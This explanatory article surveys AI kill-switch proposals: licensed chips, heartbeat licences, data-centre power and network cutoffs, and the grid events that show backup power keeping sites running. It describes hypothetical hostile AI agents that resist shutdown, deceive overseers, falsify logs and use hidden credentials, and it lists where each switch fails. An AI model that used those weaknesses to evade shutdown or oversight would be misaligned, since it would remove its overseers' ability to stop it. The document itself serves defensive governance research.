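# Shutdown mechanisms for AI that do not rely on armed human enforcers

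## What human enforcement does now and what would take its place

A shutdown mechanism for artificial intelligence, popularly called a kill switch, is a way to quickly stop an AI system or cut off what it needs, such as chips, electricity, a network connection or the accounts through which it acts. Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, and the company that controls the servers can usually just stop running the model. Shutdown is harder when the company won't or can't do so. An official order to stop ultimately depends on a human enforcement backstop, meaning the police, soldiers or other officials who can physically compel anyone who refuses to obey.

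Engineers and policy researchers have proposed shutdown mechanisms meant to work without armed human enforcers. Some would build chips that stop working when a licence expires. Others would fit data centres with power and network cutoffs that reveal any tampering, or let a monitoring system trigger the shutdown by itself.

### From the fine to the officers at the door

If a company refuses a US agency's order to stop a model, the first consequence is a fine. Under the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still in committee that September, the fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, and the Attorney General could sue in a federal district court. A judge who agrees with the government can order the company to comply. A company that ignores the judge is in contempt of court, which exposes it to further fines and its executives to jail. If the servers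 are still running after that, US marshals can go to the building and enforce the order without the company's consent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that, under any such scheme, authorities must know where the hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down.

Enforcement rarely gets as far as armed force. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which imposes an export licence requirement on one company, as Harvard Law Review explained on its blog. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to David Sacks, a former White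 House AI adviser, the administration had earlier asked the company to fix a weakness in Fable's safeguards or pull the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and the flaws it exposed were minor. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days by Rasser's count (2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request, but it obeyed an order without any officers being sent. It has staff, offices and bank accounts within reach of US courts, and wilful breach of export controls is a crime. But this was an easy case, because the company controlled access to both models and neither model resisted being turned off.

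### Why some writers want a substitute

The obvious complaint about human enforcement is that it is slow. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a page by the campaign group ControlAI, imagines a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system and might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut off electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control, and that if private firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, which would add more time. The paper sets aside civilisational emergencies, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Its concern is a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware,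 which would need to be stopped but might not be dangerous enough for anyone to break the law to do it.

Enforcers may also have the wrong picture of what is happening. Colgan and colleagues give four ways in which milder measures could fail before anyone thinks of cutting the power:

- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act.
- The AI system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it.
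- Nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause all four of these problems by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, so the four are not separate pieces of bad luck. For example, the system could keep officers at the station by convincing them that nothing is wrong.

The enforcers themselves may also come to depend on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that states have always needed their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and the paper argues that automation weakens this check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that AI should replace human operators, and raises the question of whether systems in charge of dangerous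 weapons could still allow humans to disobey.

The US government already depends to some extent on one AI company's model, and it has sided with that company in court. The Justice Department intervened on behalf of xAI in a lawsuit over gas turbines at one of the company's data centres (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). The Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security and disclosed that its forces had used xAI's model, Grok, in firing thousands of missiles in the Iran war. This dependence falls well short of enforcers being unable to function without the system they must stop, since US marshals don't need Grok to enter a building.

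### A button to press, or a permission to renew

A fail-closed device stops the machine when permission, power or a signal is missing, so the machine shuts down if nobody acts. An ordinary kill switch does nothing until somebody presses it.

A familiar example is the train driver's dead-man handle, which lets the train run only while the driver keeps showing signs of being alert. On many German-influenced railways, the driver holds down a pedal or button and must briefly release it and press it again at least every 30 seconds. A missed release triggers an emergency stop. The mechanism depends on how reliably these signs show that the driver is alert. In 2003, a driver south of Sydney had a heart attack at the controls, the dead-man brake failed to act, and the train derailed, killing seven people. Dead-man mechanisms also can't detect mistakes made by an alert driver.

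Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, has suggested a similar mechanism for AI chips. He told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that "every minute, some message must come in" from the authorities, or the chip stops working. Engineers call this message a heartbeat, or keep-alive signal. Offline licensing allows longer intervals, because the chip works without a constant network link as long as it holds a current signed licence.

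If shutdown depends on someone pressing a button, delay keeps the system running. Anyone who wants to prevent shutdown needs only to keep people from pressing the button, and confusion, argument or a dead phone line can be enough. A fail-closed device stops the system unless its permission to run is renewed, so the same delays lead to shutdown, and anyone who wants to keep the system running has to obtain a renewal.

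Chemical plants have decades of experience choosing between trips that need power to act and trips that act when power is lost. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists their protection systems as including trips, which stop a process when a measurement passes a set limit, interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and emergency shutdown. HSE's *Electrical power systems* advises that hazardous plants should fail to a safe state when they lose electricity, but adds that in certain circumstances safety requires keeping the power on. *Energise to trip?*, a slide deck from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, compares the two kinds of trip and finds the choice "less clear-cut than at first sight". Trips that need power can work, but they are more complex and offer more ways to get the design wrong, and some systems designed to act on power loss also contain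 parts that need power.

Protection equipment can also fail. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* distinguishes "safe" failures, which may stop the plant for no reason, from "dangerous" ones, which may keep the protection from working when it is needed. A dangerous failure can go unnoticed for a long time, so plants test for it on a schedule. HSE is also wary of relying on people. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a low-integrity alarm, one that a person must answer, with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. Anyone who claims a greater reduction has to treat the alarm as a full safety instrumented system.

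These numbers don't apply directly to AI. Proof tests check for random failures, and a refinery doesn't resist shutdown. An AI system that did would look for the component most likely to fail.

### Why a cooperative model is not enough

Researchers also try to train models to accept shutdown, a disposition they call corrigibility. If the training works, every switch becomes easier to use, because the model won't resist or hide. But this safeguard depends on the model's cooperation, and a system that people urgently need to stop may well be one whose training went wrong. The button and the fail-closed device are supposed to work whatever goals the model has learned, because they cut off something it needs to run.

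### Signatures, nonces and seals

A fail-closed device must distinguish genuine permissions from forgeries, and the standard tool for this is the public-key signature. An authority signs a message with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly produce a new one. A chip therefore needs to store only the public key, which its owner cannot feasibly use to forge licences.

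Someone could reuse last month's licence, because its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the chip generates a nonce, a random number used once, and accepts only a licence whose signed text contains that number.

The hardware that does the checking also needs protection. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to interfere with, while tamper-evident hardware shows detectable signs of interference, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle. Those signs help only if a person inspects the device and acts on them, which may again require sending officers to the site.

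### Who holds each switch

A shutdown order has to specify who must carry it out. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, sorts the possible interventions into levels, from chips and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", the party with technical control over the switch and the ability to carry out a shutdown order. That party may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

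Interventions at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and an infrastructure operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, with the owners of those measures acting together. Feldgoise and colleagues write that, before giving an order, officials may have to work out where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify the result.

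Colgan and colleagues arrange much the same territory as a ladder of escalating responses, and name who would have to act on each rung.

| Response, mildest first | Who has to act |
| --- | --- |
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm deploying the model |
| Voluntary network disconnection, or cancelling the system's credentials | Developer, cloud provider |
| Shutting down the model | Developer |
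| Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator |
| Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centres |
| Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government |

Even the last rung may not suffice, since data centres have backup power.

### A hostile system and a compromised operator

A mechanism meant to replace human enforcement has to pass two tests. The first is whether it can stop a capable, hostile AI that resists shutdown, acts faster than its overseers, and is skilled at deception and at breaking into computers. Stopping a model that has merely malfunctioned isn't enough.

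The other test is compromised operators. The people or organisations in charge of a system or its switch may have been deceived, threatened, bribed or hacked. They may also refuse to shut the system down. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks ordinary incentives could be enough to make them refuse. He told Hall that shutting down a system hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations, even where the switch is trivial to build. A compromised operator can also do harm by stopping a system that ought to keep running.

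The tests overlap, because a hostile AI might be the one deceiving or threatening people. They are still worth keeping separate, because a mechanism can pass one and fail the other. A mechanism that no software could bypass might depend on a single official with a key. Splitting authority among many honest officials would remove that dependence, but the scheme might still rely on a chip that a capable AI system could subvert.

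Opinion on what to build falls into four camps. Supporters of licensed chips, such as the Center for a New American Security, want processors that will not run without valid authorisation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the center's 2024 proposal. Supporters of physical cutoffs would stop a system by cutting its power and network connection at the data centre, whatever the state of its software. Supporters of automatic shutdown, including OpenAI, want monitoring to stop a dangerous system without waiting for a person to decide. Opponents consider a kill switch unreliable or dangerous in itself. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes this view.

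## The case for chips that stop without a valid licence

Supporters of licensed chips want each advanced AI chip to run only while an authority, perhaps a government regulator, keeps renewing its licence. If the authority objected to the chip's owner or use, it could shut the chip down by not renewing the licence. It wouldn't need to send anyone to the data centre or know where it was.

### Why supporters start with chips

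People can't copy a chip and send the copies around the world, as they can with an AI model or the data and algorithms behind it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls hardware "a physical and excludable resource", meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A few companies also dominate the supply chain: Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing, and ASML and some others in manufacturing equipment. High-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule could cover them without affecting phones and cars.

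Developers of the most advanced models need these chips in bulk. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of one such developer using more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for training. Someone who bypassed the licence on a few dozen chips would still be far short of that number.

The scarcity of advanced chips is a weaker argument for licensing if the aim is to control every model above a fixed level of danger. As chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to produce a model with given dangerous abilities, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. Licences on the scarcest chips would cover the newest and largest systems, but to keep covering everything dangerous, licences would have to extend to more and more ordinary hardware.

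Scarcity makes chips worth controlling, and a licence requirement would control hidden chips more reliably than a remote off button. Petrie argued in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown location if the chip is physically shielded and has no internet connection. CNAS reported that US Commerce Department officials had no reliable way of knowing who held an AI chip after its export. It described a smuggler who ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia and then shipped them to China. Somebody would have to find those chips to switch them off today, but if they needed licences, the smuggler's customers would have to apply to the authority to keep using them.

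Supporters can make the same argument about an AI system that has taken control of the computers it runs on. Such a system might be able to block a shutdown command, but it couldn't issue itself a valid licence.

Licensing would also change who can turn off a chip. At present this is usually the data centre's operator, which Feldgoise and colleagues would call the intervention owner. With licensed chips, whoever signs the licences could also do it by withholding the next one. An operator who refused to cooperate could not keep the chips running, because they would stop when their current licences expired.

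Chips take years to design and produce, so a government that waits for an emergency before asking for chips that require a licence will get them too late. O'Gara and colleagues say that research on such mechanisms "cannot be purely reactive" and should give governments and developers tools that they can later choose whether to use. Petrie gives an example of how the need might arise suddenly, in which a leading laboratory discovers that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making bioweapons. Everybody using that method would have to stop, including people who hadn't heard the news or didn't believe it.

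Chip companies might even be able to sell to more countries, because regulators who could control how customers used exported chips might have less reason to ban the exports. But O'Gara and colleagues think regulators might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls, and would probably still want other layers of defence. The more realistic benefit may therefore be that controls don't spread to further countries.

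### The 2024 proposal for governable chips

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that runs a device's basic functions) and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence.

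The licence would be a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed from time to time, like the product key for commercial software. CNAS mainly had in mind refusing a licence when the authority found that the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement, or when the chip's user rejected a legally required check on what they were doing with it. Fist suggested a more ambitious use to Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*. The rules could let a developer deploy a model only after it had scored above some threshold on a safety evaluation. Besides stopping machines in an emergency, such a licence would give the authority a say in which models anyone could run.

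Much of the technology already exists, and companies ship it in large numbers. iPhones have hardware that stops users from installing unauthorised applications, Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that the chips in its data centres are sound, and many multiplayer games rely on a security chip to prevent cheating. CNAS mentions that some firms sell chips with operating licences that let the seller deactivate certain features remotely.

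The examples don't establish that the checks would withstand a government or a rich company that badly wanted to remove them. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions generally aren't designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The proposal therefore distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and calls for stronger protection as the owner becomes less trustworthy.

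The proposal also proceeds in stages. Exporters could first use firmware updates to put an early version of the licence on chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Manufacturers would then make the devices tamper-evident, which could be enough in places that inspectors can occasionally visit. Later chips would have stronger protection, which would reduce the need for inspections.

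CNAS wanted some system for tracking who owned the chips, and inspections where required to check for tampering. Under that proposal, the licence would reduce how often inspectors had to visit but would not eliminate the visits. CNAS was mainly trying to make export controls work better, so it would be unfair to fault the proposal for still needing enforcement.

CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. In its full report, CNAS allowed another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. If the firms had started on the day of publication, the chips would have been in widespread use between mid-2029 and early 2032. CNAS recommended creating a federal working group to start the effort and promising chip companies that exports of suitably secure chips would be exempt from some future restrictions.

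By December 2024, CNAS was describing offline licensing slightly differently, as an allowance that the chip uses up. Each licence would authorise a certain amount of computation, and the chip would slow down or turn off once it had done that much. Customers would know in advance how much they could do, and they would have to renew their licences regularly, which would give the authority a chance each time to make them install security updates. The same working paper warned against badly designed hardware controls, citing the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a built-in back door through which officials could read private data. As a mechanism that policymakers could implement immediately, CNAS chose one that checks which country a chip is in, rather than licensing.

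### A version for chips that already exist

In April 2024, James Petrie published a minimal design for offline licensing that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. After the update, a chip would be disabled unless it had an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie thought that existing AI chips might be able to support this within a year, provided they had the following security features:

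- Firmware verification, so that the chip runs only firmware its maker has approved.
- Rollback protection, so that the owner can't go back to an older version without the licence check.
- Secure non-volatile memory, which keeps protected records when the power is off.

Public documentation suggested that Nvidia's H100 had all of these. The great attraction of the design was that nobody would have to wait for a new generation of chips. Regulators could also start settling the hard administrative questions, such as who gets a licence and on what legal basis, because the same answers would apply to a firmware scheme and a later hardware scheme. Petrie hoped that starting with firmware would make the hardware version arrive sooner.

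The weakness was physical attack. In a firmware scheme, the check depends on security hardware that the manufacturer built for other purposes, and a skilled attacker might need to defeat only one part of it. Petrie replied that such attacks might require expensive equipment and might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is reasonable if the worry is a training run that needs 100,000 chips, but less reassuring if far fewer would be enough to do harm.

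### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch is an attempt to remove that single point of failure. Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the ordinary circuits of an AI chip. Each block would do a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or switching packets of data left or right. A block would work only while it had authorisation, and if enough blocks stopped, the chip's calculations would become useless.

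The cycle for each block would go like this:

1. The chip powers on, and the block's usage allowance starts at zero.
2. The block generates a nonce and sends it to the authoriser, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that particular nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance.
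5. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the piece of logic that it controls.

The factory would build the public key into the circuit, and in this main design the chip holds no secret to extract. The block's security also doesn't depend on anything outside it, because the owner, the network and the rest of the chip only carry messages to and from it.

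With 128-bit nonces, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one from a previously approved licence at about one in 10<sup>25</sup>. That assumes five years of use by a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that receive two licences a day. (The paper gives the total as 36 trillion licences, but those inputs multiply to about 3.65 trillion, which makes a match ten times less likely still.)

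All this would take up little room on the chip. Engineers have built signature-checking circuits with about 9,000 logic gates each. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors per circuit. An H100 has 80 billion, so even 10,000 of these circuits would use only about 0.5% of its transistors.

Petrie argues that the design reverses the usual problem of computer security, which is that a defender has to stop every attack because an attacker needs only one success. Here, an attacker would have to get past most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the working circuits beside them. The design is meant to make unlocking 10,000 or more chips too expensive for a secret project with a billion dollars and, more ambitiously, for a nation state.

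This reasoning depends on the blocks failing separately. If a thousand identical blocks share a design error, an attack that defeats one will probably defeat the rest. Petrie suggests mixing several designs on the same chip, including some that don't need random numbers, some that use a different type of cryptography, and some that use no cryptography and rely on a large secret shared with the authoriser. However, some of those alternatives put secrets back on the chip. Mixing designs also doesn't protect the authoriser's signing keys, for which Petrie suggests requiring approval from a quorum of independent parties.

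The embedded design's disadvantage compared with the firmware one is that it needs new chips, and therefore the cooperation of the companies that design the leading ones. Petrie expects the security blocks to be compatible with existing manufacturing processes, and chip designers routinely add circuits from other companies. But thousands of extra blocks could complicate the physical layout, and a flaw in them could stop customers from using chips they are entitled to use. Each request for licences would also send roughly 10 kilobytes of data out of the chip, and the operator of a data centre with no outside connections may not want even this small amount of unexplained data leaving it.

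New chips then have to displace the old ones. This might happen faster than one would expect, because the stock of computing power has been growing so quickly. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total from Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If this continued, and every new chip had security blocks, then after 20 months the older chips would provide at most a quarter of the total, though they would still exist and be as powerful as before.

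The embedded off-switch is still a proposal. Petrie presents a design, analyses possible attacks, and bases size estimates on circuits that other engineers have built, but reports no tests on a finished chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related device, a separate processor in a tamper-protected enclosure that would monitor how a chip is used.

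O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They support offline licensing conditionally, as an option that governments and developers may choose in future if the risks warrant it or if they are dealing with less trusted actors. They also think rivals have more reason to keep an agreement if each side knows that the other's chips will stop when it breaks the rules.

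But they list a lot of work still to do, starting with robust protection against tampering, potentially up to the level of attacks by states. Designers would also have to protect owners' private data, make the mechanism work across many kinds of chips and networks, and find out how much it would cost and disrupt normal operations. Petrie is one of the authors, so this probably shouldn't be treated as an outside verdict on Petrie's work. Aarne, the first author of the CNAS proposal, has also written with Petrie. The people who have thought hardest about licensed chips are a fairly small group, and they have mostly been assessing their own or their colleagues' ideas.

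### What companies and researchers have built

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a prototype that does something close to licensing, though on a far smaller device. It uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, to build a gate in front of an AI accelerator, the part that does the heavy arithmetic. Normally the processor writes a job's settings to the accelerator one at a time, and the accelerator runs whatever it has received when the start signal comes. If faulty or hostile software changes a setting, the accelerator has no way to detect the change.

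A separate authority has to approve each job before the gate releases it. The authority encrypts the whole job, gives it a sequence number and adds a tag that only a holder of the secret key can produce. The gate checks all of this before it releases any part of the job, and it accepts only a sequence number higher than the last one. It then marks the approval as used and starts the accelerator. In tests on a small chip running a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. The check added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

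El-Hadedy designed the gate to stop software that is authorised to use an accelerator from making it do something nobody approved. The paper refers to a recent incident in which an AI agent gained access to the infrastructure of a working AI service. Although shutdown was not its purpose, the gate would be useful for it, because if the authority approved no more jobs, the accelerator would soon have nothing left that it could run. However, the approvals don't expire with time, so software that had kept an unused one could still submit it later, as long as no newer job had gone through.

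The prototype is good evidence that hardware can make an accelerator wait for outside permission while adding hardly any delay of its own. It is much weaker evidence for Petrie's design. WADJET has a single gate and relies on someone trustworthy controlling the chip's key, reset and configuration. El-Hadedy does not consider physical attacks, but resisting them is the whole reason Petrie's design has thousands of security blocks.

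Nvidia has also moved towards hardware safety controls, announcing a platform that includes Sentry, a monitor for AI agents that runs on a separate chip from the processor hosting the agent (NVIDIA, 2026). In some of the company's new systems, this chip sits on the only path between the agent's computer and the model. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds when it tries to cross its software boundary (Lacsina, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*). Lacsina calls it a safety net rather than a universal off switch, which seems right, because Sentry restricts what an agent may reach but the AI chips don't need anybody's continuing permission to run.

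In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the data could indicate which country the chips were in, but Nvidia wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

US lawmakers have also been focusing on location. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported AI chips, and the options in the draft are facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Negotiators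 were considering including the bill in the annual defence act, with the final text expected in December 2026.

A chip that reports its location is easier to find, but it keeps running. If it turns up in the wrong country, somebody still has to seize it or persuade the authorities there to do so. The bill would therefore make human enforcement easier, while a licence could sometimes replace it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America reports that the representatives never put this in writing, and that Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Even if Foster's account is accurate, it covers only tracking,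 which is easier than reliably stopping a chip while its owner tries to keep it running.

### How long a licence should last

Mark Nitzberg's one-minute heartbeat is the extreme case of a short licence. He described the idea in a brief interview and didn't offer a design. He also told Hall that an AI kill switch was still "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

Petrie would make the licences last much longer than a minute, perhaps for days, in case the connection to the authoriser failed. The operators would then have time to repair it, or to get licences by satellite or on a storage device carried to the site. A courier could not deliver a new licence every minute. Issuing one a minute would also take 720 times as many messages as Petrie's calculation, which assumes two licences a day for each block.

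Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a 28-day licence that is renewed just as it expires. The expiry dates are spread evenly. If the authority stops renewing licences on 1 March, about 3,570 chips will stop each day. Half will have stopped by 15 March, and all of them by 29 March.

The table compares this with shorter licences for the same imaginary company. The last two columns show how many chips would stop by accident because of a communications fault.

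| Licence length | Half the chips stop within | All stop within | Chips stopped by a ten-minute fault | Chips stopped by a three-day fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 days | 14 days | 28 days | about 25 | about 10,700 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | about 100 | about 42,900 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | about 700 | all 100,000 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | all 100,000 | all 100,000 |

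A refused licence and a broken cable have the same effect on the chip, because in both cases no licence arrives. So any protection against accidental faults, including early renewal, also delays a deliberate shutdown. If the company renewed each 28-day licence after 14 days, every chip would have at least two weeks left, and a three-day fault would stop none of them. But if the authority refused to renew, the first chip would take two weeks to stop, and half would still be running after three weeks.

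These figures also assume that the chips work at a constant rate. Petrie and CNAS both describe allowances that run down with computation rather than with time. A chip that worked at half its expected speed would take twice as long to use up its licence, so the authority couldn't know exactly when the last one would stop.

The best licence length depends on what the authority expects to stop. Licences of several weeks might be fine for a company that ignores a regulator, or for a batch of smuggled chips, because those disputes take a while anyway. They would be nearly useless against a hostile AI that can do serious damage in an afternoon. A one-minute heartbeat is fast enough for that, but a hospital or bank that depended on the chips would lose its AI service whenever the connection failed for more than a minute, and its managers would soon demand an exemption.

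In Petrie's design, each licence adds whatever amount the authoriser specifies, so an authority could perhaps issue long licences in quiet times and shorter ones when it was worried. It would have to make the switch early enough, because shorter licences don't affect the long ones that chips already hold.

Petrie's design could allow a shutdown to happen sooner, because the chip's usage allowance resets to zero every time it powers on, even if the previous licence had weeks left. If somebody briefly cut the electricity to a data centre, the chips would need new licences before they could do more work, and the authority could decline to issue them. An ordinary power failure would also leave the operator waiting for new licences after the power returned.

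## The case for cutting power and network at the data centre

Licensing works only on chips with a built-in licence check, but every chip needs electricity. Supporters of physical cutoffs therefore want a way to cut the power at the data centre, which would stop old chips as well as new ones. They also want a way to cut the network connection, because an AI system can do little outside the building without one.

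### One site is easy, the whole world is not

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, bases the case on software's need for a physical machine. An AI system can't plug a cable back in unless it has a robot or a person to do it. Vermeer told Hall that making a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", because "you literally unplug a cable". Defenders have to know where the system is running, but in September 2026 Vermeer thought local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far. He called acting on a global scale "almost impossible".

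Ten months earlier, Vermeer had published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a RAND paper about an AI system that has already spread around the world and threatens humanity. Vermeer assesses three options the United States might try alone and at short notice: damaging electronics with the pulse from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system. The paper concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

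The pulse might not work, because buildings shield the equipment inside them to varying degrees, and nobody could learn how well without setting one off. It would also wreck power and communications that people would need to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for an attack. The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down would require many companies and governments to cooperate. A shutdown would greatly harm everyone who depends on the internet, and would at best contain the system without removing it. The hunting tools are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

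A cutoff at one site avoids most of these problems. The operator can test it when demand is low and restore power after a false alarm. Vermeer deliberately left local measures out of the paper's analysis, but suggests that authorities who can identify specific targets might prefer to cut power to a group of data centres, or even a region, rather than use a nuclear pulse.

The case is weaker if nobody knows which site to cut off. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could train one. If copies are already running elsewhere, cutting the power at one site stops only the copy there.

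### Why the power cut comes last

The Brown University paper's ladder of six responses puts disconnection from the electricity grid at the top because it is the least precise and the most costly. Each response has its own way of failing:

| Response | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, or cancelling credentials | The system has accounts that no human knows about |
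| 3. Shutting down the model | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | The data centre's operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Officials must reach many private companies, and one missed path may be enough for the system |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system is using computers abroad |

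Colgan and colleagues already see signs of trouble on the first two rungs. AI agents in tests may have been able to evade monitoring, and agents have obtained and used accounts that their operators didn't know about.

The paper illustrates the ladder with an imaginary mid-sized company that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cybersecurity work and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. The company sees nothing wrong because the agent is falsifying its logs. Cancelling the agent's credentials doesn't work, because nobody has a complete list of them. The original developer can't shut it down either, because it kept no control over the adapted version or the hardware.

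In this scenario, the agent runs at a known address, and the owner of the building could stop it in minutes. The data centre is therefore the most promising place for a shutdown mechanism that doesn't wait for a person. If the equipment cut the power by default, the shutdown would work even if the operator was asleep or didn't answer the phone. An operator who was actively trying to keep the system running would be a harder problem.

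### When the grid connection failed

Unlike measures inside the building, disconnection by the electricity utility doesn't need the operator's help, but it may not shut the data centre down. Colgan and colleagues report that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Two disturbances in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, match their description.

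On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres in the area switched to their own supplies, and demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that some of the backup equipment counted the dips and, after several in quick succession, stayed off the grid until staff reconnected it by hand.

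A similar but larger event happened on 22 July 2026. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, treats the NERC investigation as the precedent. A line fault in Ashburn led large data centres to switch briefly to backup generators, and demand fell by more than three gigawatts within seconds, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts the drop at 3.8 gigawatts, the largest such event in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states.

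PJM lost 3.8 gigawatts of demand, but the data centres' backup equipment was working as intended. After the event, PJM began considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected during short disturbances. These would protect the grid from sudden swings, but the backup generators would presumably still start if a utility deliberately cut a site off.

Neither event shows how long a data centre could run without grid power, because both faults were brief and nobody was trying to shut the sites down. Many data centres keep enough diesel on site for a day or two and have contracts for further deliveries. A utility could probably shut one down eventually if fuel deliveries also stopped. That might be good enough against a stubborn company, but it would give a hostile AI far too much time.

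US officials have also come to rely on data centres being able to run without the grid, and generally expect them to keep working when told to leave it. In July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators during a heatwave, which left more electricity for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Under an order that October, large customers could be directed to backup power (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

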